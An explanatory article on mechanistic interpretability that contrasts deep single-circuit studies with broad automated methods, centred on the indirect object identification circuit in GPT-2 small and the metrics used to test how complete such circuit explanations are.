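# Deep Single-Circuit Case Studies and Broad Automated Coverage in Mechanistic Interpretability

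## Two ways of explaining what a model does

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers measure and alter what happens inside a network, and try to describe the algorithm they find in terms a person can follow. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training determines the algorithm the network uses, without producing a description of it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

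In a deep case study, researchers spend months explaining as much as they can of one behaviour, such as a language model's ability to finish a sentence with the right person's name. In broad automated coverage, they run algorithms or AI systems over a whole model to collect brief explanations of thousands or even millions of its parts. Comparing the two approaches first requires some idea of what those parts are.

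### Inside a transformer

Most of this work now concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and other language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers several hundred long in small models and tens of thousands long in big ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer only adds to the vectors and never overwrites them. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it, and the stream does no processing of its own.

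Each layer adds two things: the output of its attention heads and the output of its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once that layer's heads have made their additions. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest score marks the likeliest next token. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can ask how much of it any one head or block put in. Few other kinds of network have a stream as purely additive as this one.

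Attention heads move information between positions. For the token at position $i$, a head computes weights $A_{ij}$ over that position and the earlier ones (the weights sum to one), and adds to the stream

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that training has fixed. So the weights determine where a head takes information from, and the matrices determine what it carries across. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It spreads the vector over a larger set of units, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, credit these blocks with much of the transforming of features and the retrieval of facts. The intermediate numbers that a network produces on a particular input are its activations.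 They change with every prompt, while the weights stay put.

A model's computation graph has a node for every head and MLP block, and an arrow wherever the output of one can reach the input of another. It has many arrows because every component adds to a stream that all the later ones draw on. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that the field often studies, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so it has 144 heads in addition to its MLP blocks. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour.

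Their nodes were mostly whole attention heads. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had earlier built circuits from a finer unit, the feature. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a particular combination of neurons, that represents something recognisable such as a curve or a dog's head. Single neurons would be easier to use, and sometimes they work, but one neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in *Zoom In*, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, there are in effect 25 connections to disentangle.

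*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that a model's activity can be broken down into learned features in more than one way, so two careful researchers could list different parts for the same network.

### A circuit of two heads

The standard small example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in a toy transformer with two layers and no MLP blocks. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, illustrate it with a text that mentions "Mr Dursley", in the pieces "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off after a second "Mr D". The model continues with "urs". Two heads do the work:

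1. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds to each position some information about the token just before it. The stream at "urs" now carries a mark that amounts to "comes after D".
2. In the second layer, an induction head at the final "D" puts its attention weight on the position with that mark, and copies the token it finds there, "urs", towards the output.

One way to test whether these two heads are responsible is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. The crude version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual output as a rough constant. They instead replaced the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies among those prompts and keeps whatever they share, so what the ablation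 removes depends on the choice of reference set. If the account of the induction circuit is right, ablating the previous-token head should ruin the prediction of "urs" even though the induction head is intact, because the induction head no longer has a mark to match.

Activation patching replaces an activation with another one, rather than deleting it as ablation does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe it as measuring how the output would have changed if one component's output had come from a different input. Suppose a second prompt is identical except that the name is Dawson, in the pieces "D", "aws" and "on". A researcher runs the model on it, saves the induction head's output at the last position, and then runs the Dursley prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own. If this head carries the answer, the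 prediction should shift from "urs" towards "aws", even though the prompt still says Dursley. Patching can therefore show what information a component carries, while ablation mostly shows whether the component matters.

### Locating and explaining

Either test can identify the two heads, but someone still had to propose the account of marks and copying and then check it. Localisation means finding which components take part in a behaviour. Explanation also requires saying what each component does and how they produce the behaviour together. The two are easy to confuse because a finished circuit diagram shows both.

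*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a two-layer transformer that outputs, at each point in a sequence, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Localisation identifies the components involved, which are the MLP block in the first layer and one attention head in the second. Explanation adds that the MLP block marks each x and the attention head combines the marks into a running fraction. Khan and colleagues observe that algorithms now do much of the localisation, while explanation remains largely manual and hard to scale.

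The usual order of work helps explain why. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as follows. Researchers choose a task and a set of prompts that exercise it. They decide what will count as a node, and use interventions such as patching to separate the relevant nodes from the rest. Then they guess what a node does, design an experiment to test the guess, and repeat until they are satisfied with the explanation. Finally, they check the whole circuit against the model. There is no set method for making the guesses, and papers rarely show how they were made, mostly presenting only the final explanation.

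*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a fairly demanding standard for mechanistic explanations. An explanation must identify particular components or features, show how they fit together into a circuit, predict what happens on new examples, and be testable by intervention. A list of heads alone doesn't meet this standard, even if many ablations support it, because it gives no basis for predicting what the model will do with a new kind of prompt.

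### Depth, breadth and coverage

A claim that a method covers more of a model can mean that it covers more behaviours, more components, or more of the input distribution (the range of inputs the model might receive). A method can improve one kind of coverage without improving the others. A team that studies ten tasks instead of one has covered more behaviours but may have left most of the network unexamined. Software that labels every neuron has covered all the components of one kind but may not explain any behaviour from start to finish. A circuit that researchers derived from one sentence pattern might already include all the necessary components, but they would still need to test it on more varied prompts before they could say that it describes the behaviour users encounter.

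Circuit diagrams don't show the input distribution, so it is easy to forget. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a task, which average over a data set of prompts, from circuits for a single query. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Joseph Miller and others in which performance varied so much within one task that a circuit could approximate the average well but any individual prompt poorly.

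The coverage needed depends on the purpose. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that understanding a model over a narrow range of tasks might be enough to monitor it for one kind of behaviour. Arguing that a model contains no mechanism for some dangerous ability requires covering every component, though perhaps with only a shallow description of each. Formally proving something about the model's behaviour would require covering the whole distribution.

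Someone planning a study mostly has to choose its depth, meaning how much of one behaviour it accounts for, and its breadth, meaning how many behaviours it examines. Researchers can measure part of depth by ablating everything outside a circuit and seeing how much of the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. But a circuit can score well on this test even if nobody understands any of it, so depth also requires identifying the components' roles and testing them. The main kinds of study compare roughly as follows on depth and breadth.

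| Kind of study | Depth | Breadth | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made circuit study | High: components with tested roles | One behaviour | Prompts for one task |
| Automated localisation | Low to medium: components without roles | Any task for which someone can write suitable prompts | Prompts for each task |
| Feature dictionary with automatic labels | Low: a short label per feature | Very many behaviours, none followed from input to output | Large samples of text |
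| Attribution graph (a diagram of the features behind one output) | Medium: intermediate steps, in an approximate copy of the model | Many behaviours, one output at a time | A single prompt |
| AI agent working on a located circuit | Medium: proposed roles, with tests of uneven quality | Any circuit that someone has already located | Prompts for each task |

No kind of study is yet both deep and broad. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and Sharkey and colleagues criticize "streetlight interpretability", the habit of choosing tasks because they are simple to study. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, finds that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks. According to the same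 review, algorithms that locate circuits automatically save labour but still trade causal reliability against compute, so some depth is lost before researchers begin explaining the circuit.

### From vision models to interpretability agents

Barez and colleagues trace interest in the inner workings of neural networks back to the 1980s, and by 2015 researchers were finding single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks or line length. The current programme dates from 2020, when Olah and colleagues proposed treating individual neurons, and even individual weights, as worth thousands of hours of study. They studied InceptionV1 by hand and promised both detailed studies of single features and broad overviews of all the features they understood. The most thorough of the detailed studies was of neurons that detect curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked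 out the algorithm from the weights and then built an artificial network from scratch on the same ideas. Its neurons responded much like the original ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations, which is strong evidence for the explanation.

Research then turned to language models. Elhage and colleagues began with toy models and reported much less success with MLP layers than with attention. Yao and Prakash (2024) write in *Circuit Discovery* that most work on mechanisms before 2022 dealt with particular features or neurons, and that researchers began to map the entire circuit for a task only in 2022. Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name to end a sentence, and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that prunes connections from the model's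 computational graph and tests whether the behaviour survives. In the same year, Steven Bills and colleagues had one language model write descriptions of another's neurons.

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. By mid-2024, they could extract millions of features from models with billions of parameters. Attribution graphs, which trace how such features lead to a particular output, followed in 2025. In 2026, Khan and colleagues and Haklay and colleagues each gave the explaining step to interpretability agents, AI systems that plan and run experiments on another model. Barez and colleagues still recommend a division of labour in which "automation provides breadth, and humans provide depth", but the agents are an attempt to automate depth as well.

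Whether the advice is sound depends on what each approach has produced for the months of work or computing time it took, and on how far a finished case study applies to other prompts, tasks and models. If circuits recur widely, one deep study can save researchers from doing many others. Otherwise, as Rai and colleagues point out, researchers must start afresh with each model and task. Anyone who has to argue that a model is safe to deploy also faces the harder question of which claims either kind of evidence can support, alone or together.

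## Working out one behaviour in depth: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues set out to explain how, and many manual circuit studies have since followed their procedure. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda counted the result as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. Researchers still use it to learn circuit analysis and try out methods. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, has a tutorial on the task, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the published circuit as its reference to test whether circuits also explain a model's mistakes.

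### Choosing a behaviour, prompts and a score

Mary is the indirect object (IO) of the second clause and John is its subject (S), so the team called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple rule solves it: list the names so far, strike out any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The team picked the task largely because such a rule exists. A behaviour made of discrete steps is more likely to depend on discrete parts of the model than one built from thousands of weak word associations. The team admitted that success on such a tidy task is weak evidence about how hard the rest of the model would be to explain. They chose a real language model over a toy one, which would have been easier to understand completely, because findings from GPT-2 are more likely to hold in bigger models.

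They then needed prompts in bulk. They wrote 15 templates, used each with the two names in either order, and filled the blanks from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Every filler is a single token, so the words of a template stay at the same positions from prompt to prompt and a researcher can average over them. Sentences collected from the web would have covered more of what the model does with names, but they would have made such averages meaningless. In the example sentence, five positions matter:

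- IO, the name "Mary"
- S1, the first "John"
- S1+1, the token after it, "went"
- S2, the second "John"
- END, the final "to", where the model makes its prediction

The main score is the logit difference, averaged over prompts:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{IO}) - \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{S})\big]$$

Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, so a logit difference of $d$ makes the right name $e^d$ times as probable as the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, the mean difference was 3.56, a factor of about 35, and the right name was more probable than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

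The logit difference ignores anything that raises the logits of both names equally. The obvious alternative, the probability of the right name, averaged only 49 per cent, and it also changes whenever the model becomes more or less likely to write some other word, such as "the", instead of a name. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can also divide the logit difference among the heads, apart from a final rescaling. But a circuit derived from the logit difference won't explain how the model comes to expect a name.

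An average can also hide failures on particular names. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) covers all nine million prompts that fit the original templates with the subject's name first. The model fails for a noticeable fraction of the names, and for Lisa it doesn't do the task at all. GPT-2 small got 79.7 per cent of prompts right in the run described in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The gap from 99.3 per cent presumably comes from different prompts or a stricter definition of success.

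### Building the contrast

Ablation and patching both need replacement values. For each IOI prompt, Wang and colleagues took these from an "ABC prompt", which uses the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name repeats, so the rule gives no answer. Replacing a head's output with its output on the ABC prompt therefore removes whatever information the head carried about the repetition and keeps most of the rest.

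In an early version of the work, the team ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over the IOI prompts. These averages no longer identified any particular name, but they still indicated that some name was repeated, because every IOI prompt repeats one. Ablating the heads that detect repetition therefore had little effect, and those heads looked unimportant. The team switched to averages over ABC prompts, in which no name is repeated. They also averaged within one template at a time, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

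Another option is to swap the two names throughout the prompt, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a later study of the same heads, does. This changes the answer but keeps the pattern of positions. It works for finding heads that carry a name, but would miss a head that carries only the position of the repeated name.

### Tracing backwards from the output

Activation patching measures a head's total effect, including its effects through later heads. Connecting two heads in a circuit diagram requires measuring the effect along a single route, and Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to do this. The sender is the earlier head, and the receiver is the component it might influence.

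1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on its ABC partner, and save all the activations.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender's output taken from the ABC prompt and every other head held at its saved IOI output. Save the input that now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the IOI prompt a last time with only the receiver's input changed to the saved value, let everything after it recompute, and record the logit difference.

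Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route through a third head, so a large drop in the score means that the direct route matters. The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They let the MLPs recompute in step 2, which meant they didn't have to trace routes through the MLPs separately. As a result, an arrow in the finished diagram can include MLP computation that the diagram doesn't show.

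The team started from the output because they found it easiest to work backwards. With the final logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero). From END, these heads put an average of 59 per cent of their attention on the IO position, so the team guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name-mover heads.

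Attention patterns alone could not confirm that the heads copied names, so the team tested this separately. They took the residual stream at a name's position, after the first MLP block, and multiplied it by the head's output and value matrices, as if the head had attended only to that name. They then converted the result to logits and checked whether the same name was among the top five. This happened in over 95 per cent of cases for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

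Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had the opposite effect and raised the logit difference. These heads also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign reversed, they passed the copying test 98 per cent of the time. The team called them negative name-mover heads and speculated that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

The team next asked why the name-movers attend to Mary and not to John. An attention weight depends on how well a query vector, computed at the position that receives the information, matches a key vector, computed at the position that supplies it. A third vector, the value, contains the information the head moves. Earlier heads could act through any of the three. The team concentrated on the queries because the values seemed only to copy names, and the key at "Mary" comes too early in the sentence to reflect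 the repetition.

Path patching with the name-movers' queries as the receiver identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once made the name-movers attend more to S1 and less to IO. These heads therefore normally keep the name-movers' attention away from John, and the team named them S-inhibition heads.

These four attend mostly from END to S2, but that leaves open what they carry. They could carry the name itself ("avoid John") or a position ("avoid the place where this name first occurred"). The team built prompts that separate the two. Swapping the first two names in a sentence reverses the position signal and keeps the name signal. Using random names in the same pattern keeps the position signal and makes the name signal useless. Patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with a reversed position signal took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the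 model now preferred John. Outputs from prompts with random names only lowered it to 2.45. Across all six combinations, the results fit

$$F \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

with a mean error of 7 per cent of the original score. Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position thus counts for more than twice as much as the name.

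The S-inhibition heads don't attend to S1, so they must get its position from heads that act at S2. By path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values, the team found two heads that attend from S2 to S1, which they called duplicate-token heads, and two that attend from S2 to S1+1, as an induction head would. They then found two previous-token heads by patching into the induction heads' keys. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys revealed three more heads with less distinct attention patterns.

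To check these roles, the team ran the model on sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, instead of the IOI templates. A head that detects duplicates should attend to the earlier copy of a token even in meaningless text. Both duplicate-token heads were among the three heads that did this most. The previous-token heads ranked first and second on a similar score for their role, and the two clear induction heads were among the top five for theirs. Head 0.10, one of the heads whose role was less clear, did not stand out as a duplicate detector in this test, although it does attend to the earlier copy of a repeated name in ordinary text.

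### One sentence through 26 heads

The finished circuit keeps 87 per cent of the logit difference when every other head is ablated. It has these parts:

| Class | Heads | Position | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Marks "went" as coming after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
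| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Turns the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Raises "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lowers "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Names, in various ways | Mostly raises "Mary" when the name-movers are missing |

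In the example, the previous-token heads act first, adding a mark at "went" that amounts to "comes after John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first one and add its position to the stream. The induction heads attend to the mark at "went" and add a similar pointer. Later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer, whereas the induction head in the Dursley example copied the token it found, which here would mean predicting "went" after "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the later heads use this pointer.

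At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads copy the pointer from the second "John" into the stream, where it enters the name-movers' queries. The name-movers therefore attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. The negative name-movers lower that logit, but not enough to change the answer.

### Where the explanation runs out

The team found the backup heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name-movers, they knocked out all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Someone who had run only that ablation would have concluded that the name-movers hardly matter. Repeating the path patching in the ablated model showed that other heads had compensated.

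The team kept eight of those heads, using a 2 per cent cut-off that they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name-movers. Two copy both names about equally, one favours John, and one attends to S2 and writes negatively. In an earlier abstract, Wang and colleagues counted 28 heads in the circuit instead of 26. Deciding which components belong to a circuit is partly a matter of judgement, especially when their individual effects are small.

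A bigger gap is that the circuit diagram assigns no role to the MLP blocks. Knocking out any single block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, and knocking out the first alone also made it negative. So the task depends on the MLPs. The team concentrated on attention heads because only heads move information between positions, which is a sensible place to start on this task. But the 87 per cent figure was measured with all the MLPs still running.

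If the model chooses a name by ruling out repeated ones, repeating the right answer should confuse it. To test this, the team added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses. The model then preferred John, the wrong answer, 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The explanation correctly predicted a failure outside the original templates, which is evidence for it, though the team conceded that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

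The same experiment also counts against the explanation. With both names repeated, the rule eliminates both and leaves no answer, yet the model still got more than three-quarters of the prompts right. *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't* makes this point. Wang and colleagues saw that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these prompts too, which their analysis doesn't cover. Even within the original templates, the logit difference varies by about 40 per cent between prompts. The team could not explain this variation and suspected that each template uses a slightly different circuit. A wider set of templates would have exposed such differences earlier, but the averages would have been harder to interpret.

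### What it cost

Wang and colleagues, a team of five, did not report how long the work took, but the gaps they left give some idea of the effort involved. They skipped checks on the weights of the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. They did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, and they looked only briefly at GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads that directly affect the output attend to neither name.

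Software can run a path-patching sweep over all the heads without supervision, so the human work comes between sweeps. Almost every class in the table needed a different test, and the name and position signals needed six purpose-built data sets. Using the result took less work. One member of the team found the prompts that repeat the right answer after about an hour of thought.

Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where the team did the work, soon came to doubt that such effort was worthwhile. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, an author of the IOI paper, and Ryan Greenblatt describe turning pessimistic around December 2022, a month after the paper appeared. They had come to think that papers in the field implied a better understanding than researchers had. When they listed concrete uses for a model's internals, they also kept finding an easier method that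 didn't need a human-readable explanation. Neither disputes what the heads in this circuit do, and Shlegeris says that interpretability research may still be good for other reasons.

### Copy suppression

The "negative name-mover" behaviour turned out to be one case of a more general one. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of IOI prompts. They found that it mostly lowers the logits of words that earlier layers predict and that already appear in the context. Given "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

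They checked this account against the weights, much as the IOI team had tested copying. For 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7 per cent, when the token is predicted, the head's strongest match is the token itself.

They then removed everything else the head does. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the attended token, and only its attention to the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. To score what remained, they used the KL divergence $D$, which measures how far the output probabilities move from the intact model's:

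$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped head}}}{D_{\text{ablated head}}}$$

The result was 76.9 per cent. The explanation covers only one head, but across the model's whole training distribution, whereas the IOI study covered 26 heads on 15 templates. It also explains the earlier finding. In an IOI prompt the name-movers predict "Mary", which has already occurred, so head 10.7 suppresses it. McDougall and colleagues could not say exactly when or how strongly the head acts in a given context, and they had no comparable account for larger models. Studying this one head took five people, with support from a summer research programme.

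### Why ablated heads seem to repair themselves

Copy suppression also partly explains self-repair, the effect seen with the backup heads, in which later components make up some of the loss after an ablation. If someone ablates the name-movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less, which offsets some of the loss. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose after the ablation, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total rise.

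The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name-movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops. The cause of this change is less clear, since removing from their input the direction that represents the predicted name had little effect on most of them.

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so might encourage redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole cause.

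Layer normalisation produces some of the effect without any other head. This step rescales the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes logits. Removing a head's output can shrink the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) isolated this in a head from the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling could compensate. Setting that head's output to zero sometimes raised the logit difference, even when the head had contributed positively to it.

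Ahmad and colleagues question whether the later heads are repairing anything. They took name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 and, instead of deleting their output, turned the signal about the right name down by degrees. Call the strength of the signal $\lambda$, with 1 for the normal value, 0 for no information about which name is right, and −1 for the value from the prompt with the names exchanged. A head that switches on only in an emergency should stay flat as $\lambda$ falls and then jump. They found that the contributions of seven of the ten circuit heads in the last two layers followed a straight line,

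$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

where $a$ and $\gamma$ are constants for each head, and $\gamma$ was negative for all seven. These heads respond to the name-movers in the intact model too, and ablation only releases an opposition that was already there. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times the next largest.

Of the other three heads, 11.10 had a curved response that became straight once the researchers also controlled head 10.7. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response. The straight line holds only within the normal range of activations, and Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out components elsewhere that do switch on after damage. For IOI, though, their result makes "backup" a misleading name for most of the heads called that. It also complicates the standard ablation, because replacing head 9.6's output with its average took the signal outside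 the normal range on 40 per cent of prompt pairs. The same ablation is therefore quite a different intervention on different prompts.

Later work also gives other estimates of the circuit's size. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that the smallest set of heads sufficient for the behaviour, at a threshold of 0.9, consists of three S-inhibition heads. No pair of heads in the model scores above 0.466. Variengien, one of the original team, instead scrambled most of what the circuit leaves out, down to individual connections between heads. On average, only 22 per cent of the logit difference remained, with wide variation between prompts. His best guess is that the published circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, but that many other paths also matter and nobody can yet describe them briefly.

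## Testing how complete an explanation is

The IOI circuit's scores of 87 and 22 per cent can both be right, because Wang and colleagues' test kept many of the connections that Variengien scrambled. Such a percentage means little unless the reader knows what the researchers removed and what they left intact.

The tests also differ in what they examine. The weaker ones check a list of components, and the stronger ones check what the components are supposed to do. Roughly from weak to strong, they are:

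| Test | What researchers do | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Ablate everything outside the circuit | These components are enough for the average score on these prompts |
| Completeness | Remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compare | The list includes the backups |
| Minimality | Remove each component from an already weakened circuit | Every component on the list contributes something |
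| Causal scrubbing | Swap activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent | The stated roles fit the behaviour on this data set |
| Rebuilding by hand | Set a network's weights from the explanation alone | The stated algorithm is enough to produce the responses |
| Compact proof | Use the explanation to derive a worst-case bound on accuracy | The model is at least this accurate over the whole stated distribution |

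The order of causal scrubbing and rebuilding is debatable, since each can catch mistakes that the other misses.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for a circuit. (Later work added consistency and specificity, which concern whether a circuit recurs across examples and matters only for its own task.) Let $F(C)$ be the mean logit difference when every head outside the circuit $C$ has its average output over ABC prompts, and $F(M)$ the mean for the intact model. Faithfulness requires a small gap between the two. For the IOI circuit, the gap is

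$$|F(M) - F(C)| = |3.56 - 3.10| = 0.46$$

which is 13 per cent of 3.56 and leaves the familiar 87.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit half the mechanism. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and gets the right answer if either one works. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but a researcher who found only one would wrongly predict that ablating it ruins the behaviour. Completeness rules this out by requiring the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

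$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that the heads in $K$ are ablated too. If $K$ is the whole of the circuit that the researcher found, nothing remains of that circuit, but the model still works and the score is large.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. When they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name-movers, every incompleteness score was small. They then built subsets one node at a time, choosing each node to maximise the score, and reached scores of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not interpret most of them. The circuit therefore looks complete when tested by removing the heads a person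 would think to remove, but an algorithmic search for counterexamples shows that it is badly incomplete.

Minimality guards against the opposite error, a list padded with irrelevant heads. For each node $v$ in the circuit, there should be some subset $K$ of the others for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The subset is needed because a head may contribute little until similar heads are gone. For most heads, the team removed the rest of the head's class first. Every node then changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a low bar, given that the researchers could pick whichever $K$ made the node look useful. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces such judgements with statistical tests. A published circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test, but two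 of the circuits examined could lose 20 per cent of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative and backup name-movers and the heads whose roles were less clear. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, probably because it omits the negative name-movers, which lower the score. But knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, since the model then did much better than the circuit with the same heads knocked out. Optimising for faithfulness alone would therefore lead to choosing the wrong circuit. On the subsets found by search, though, the full circuit did about as badly as the simpler one.

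If the paper had exchanged its descriptions of the duplicate-token heads and the S-inhibition heads, every number above would be the same.

### The ablation is part of the claim

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the ablation methods in seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole heads or single connections, whether they used averages or activations from one contrasting prompt as replacement values, and whether they ablated at every position in the text or spared the positions that the circuit specifies.

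These choices change the IOI result considerably. Wang and colleagues described a circuit made of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, at the positions in the original description, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Replacing activations with those from single ABC prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every position lowered the scores further. Depending on the combination of choices, a score could exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero.

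Even the arithmetic matters. With $d_C$ and $d_M$ as the logit differences of the circuit and the model on one prompt, the score could be either of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d_C}{d_M}\right]$$

The original 87 per cent is the ratio of the averages, and averaging each prompt's ratio instead gives a substantially higher figure. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model gave both names nearly equal probability and the denominator was close to zero. Scores on ordinary prompts also varied widely, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points.

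Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct ablation, using the small transformer that outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection in it gives an attention head only the positions of the tokens. Those positions are the same in every input, so replacing the activation with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection seems irrelevant. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information, which makes the connection seem essential. People compiled this model from a known program, so nobody disputes how it works, but they can disagree about whether working out positions is part of the task.

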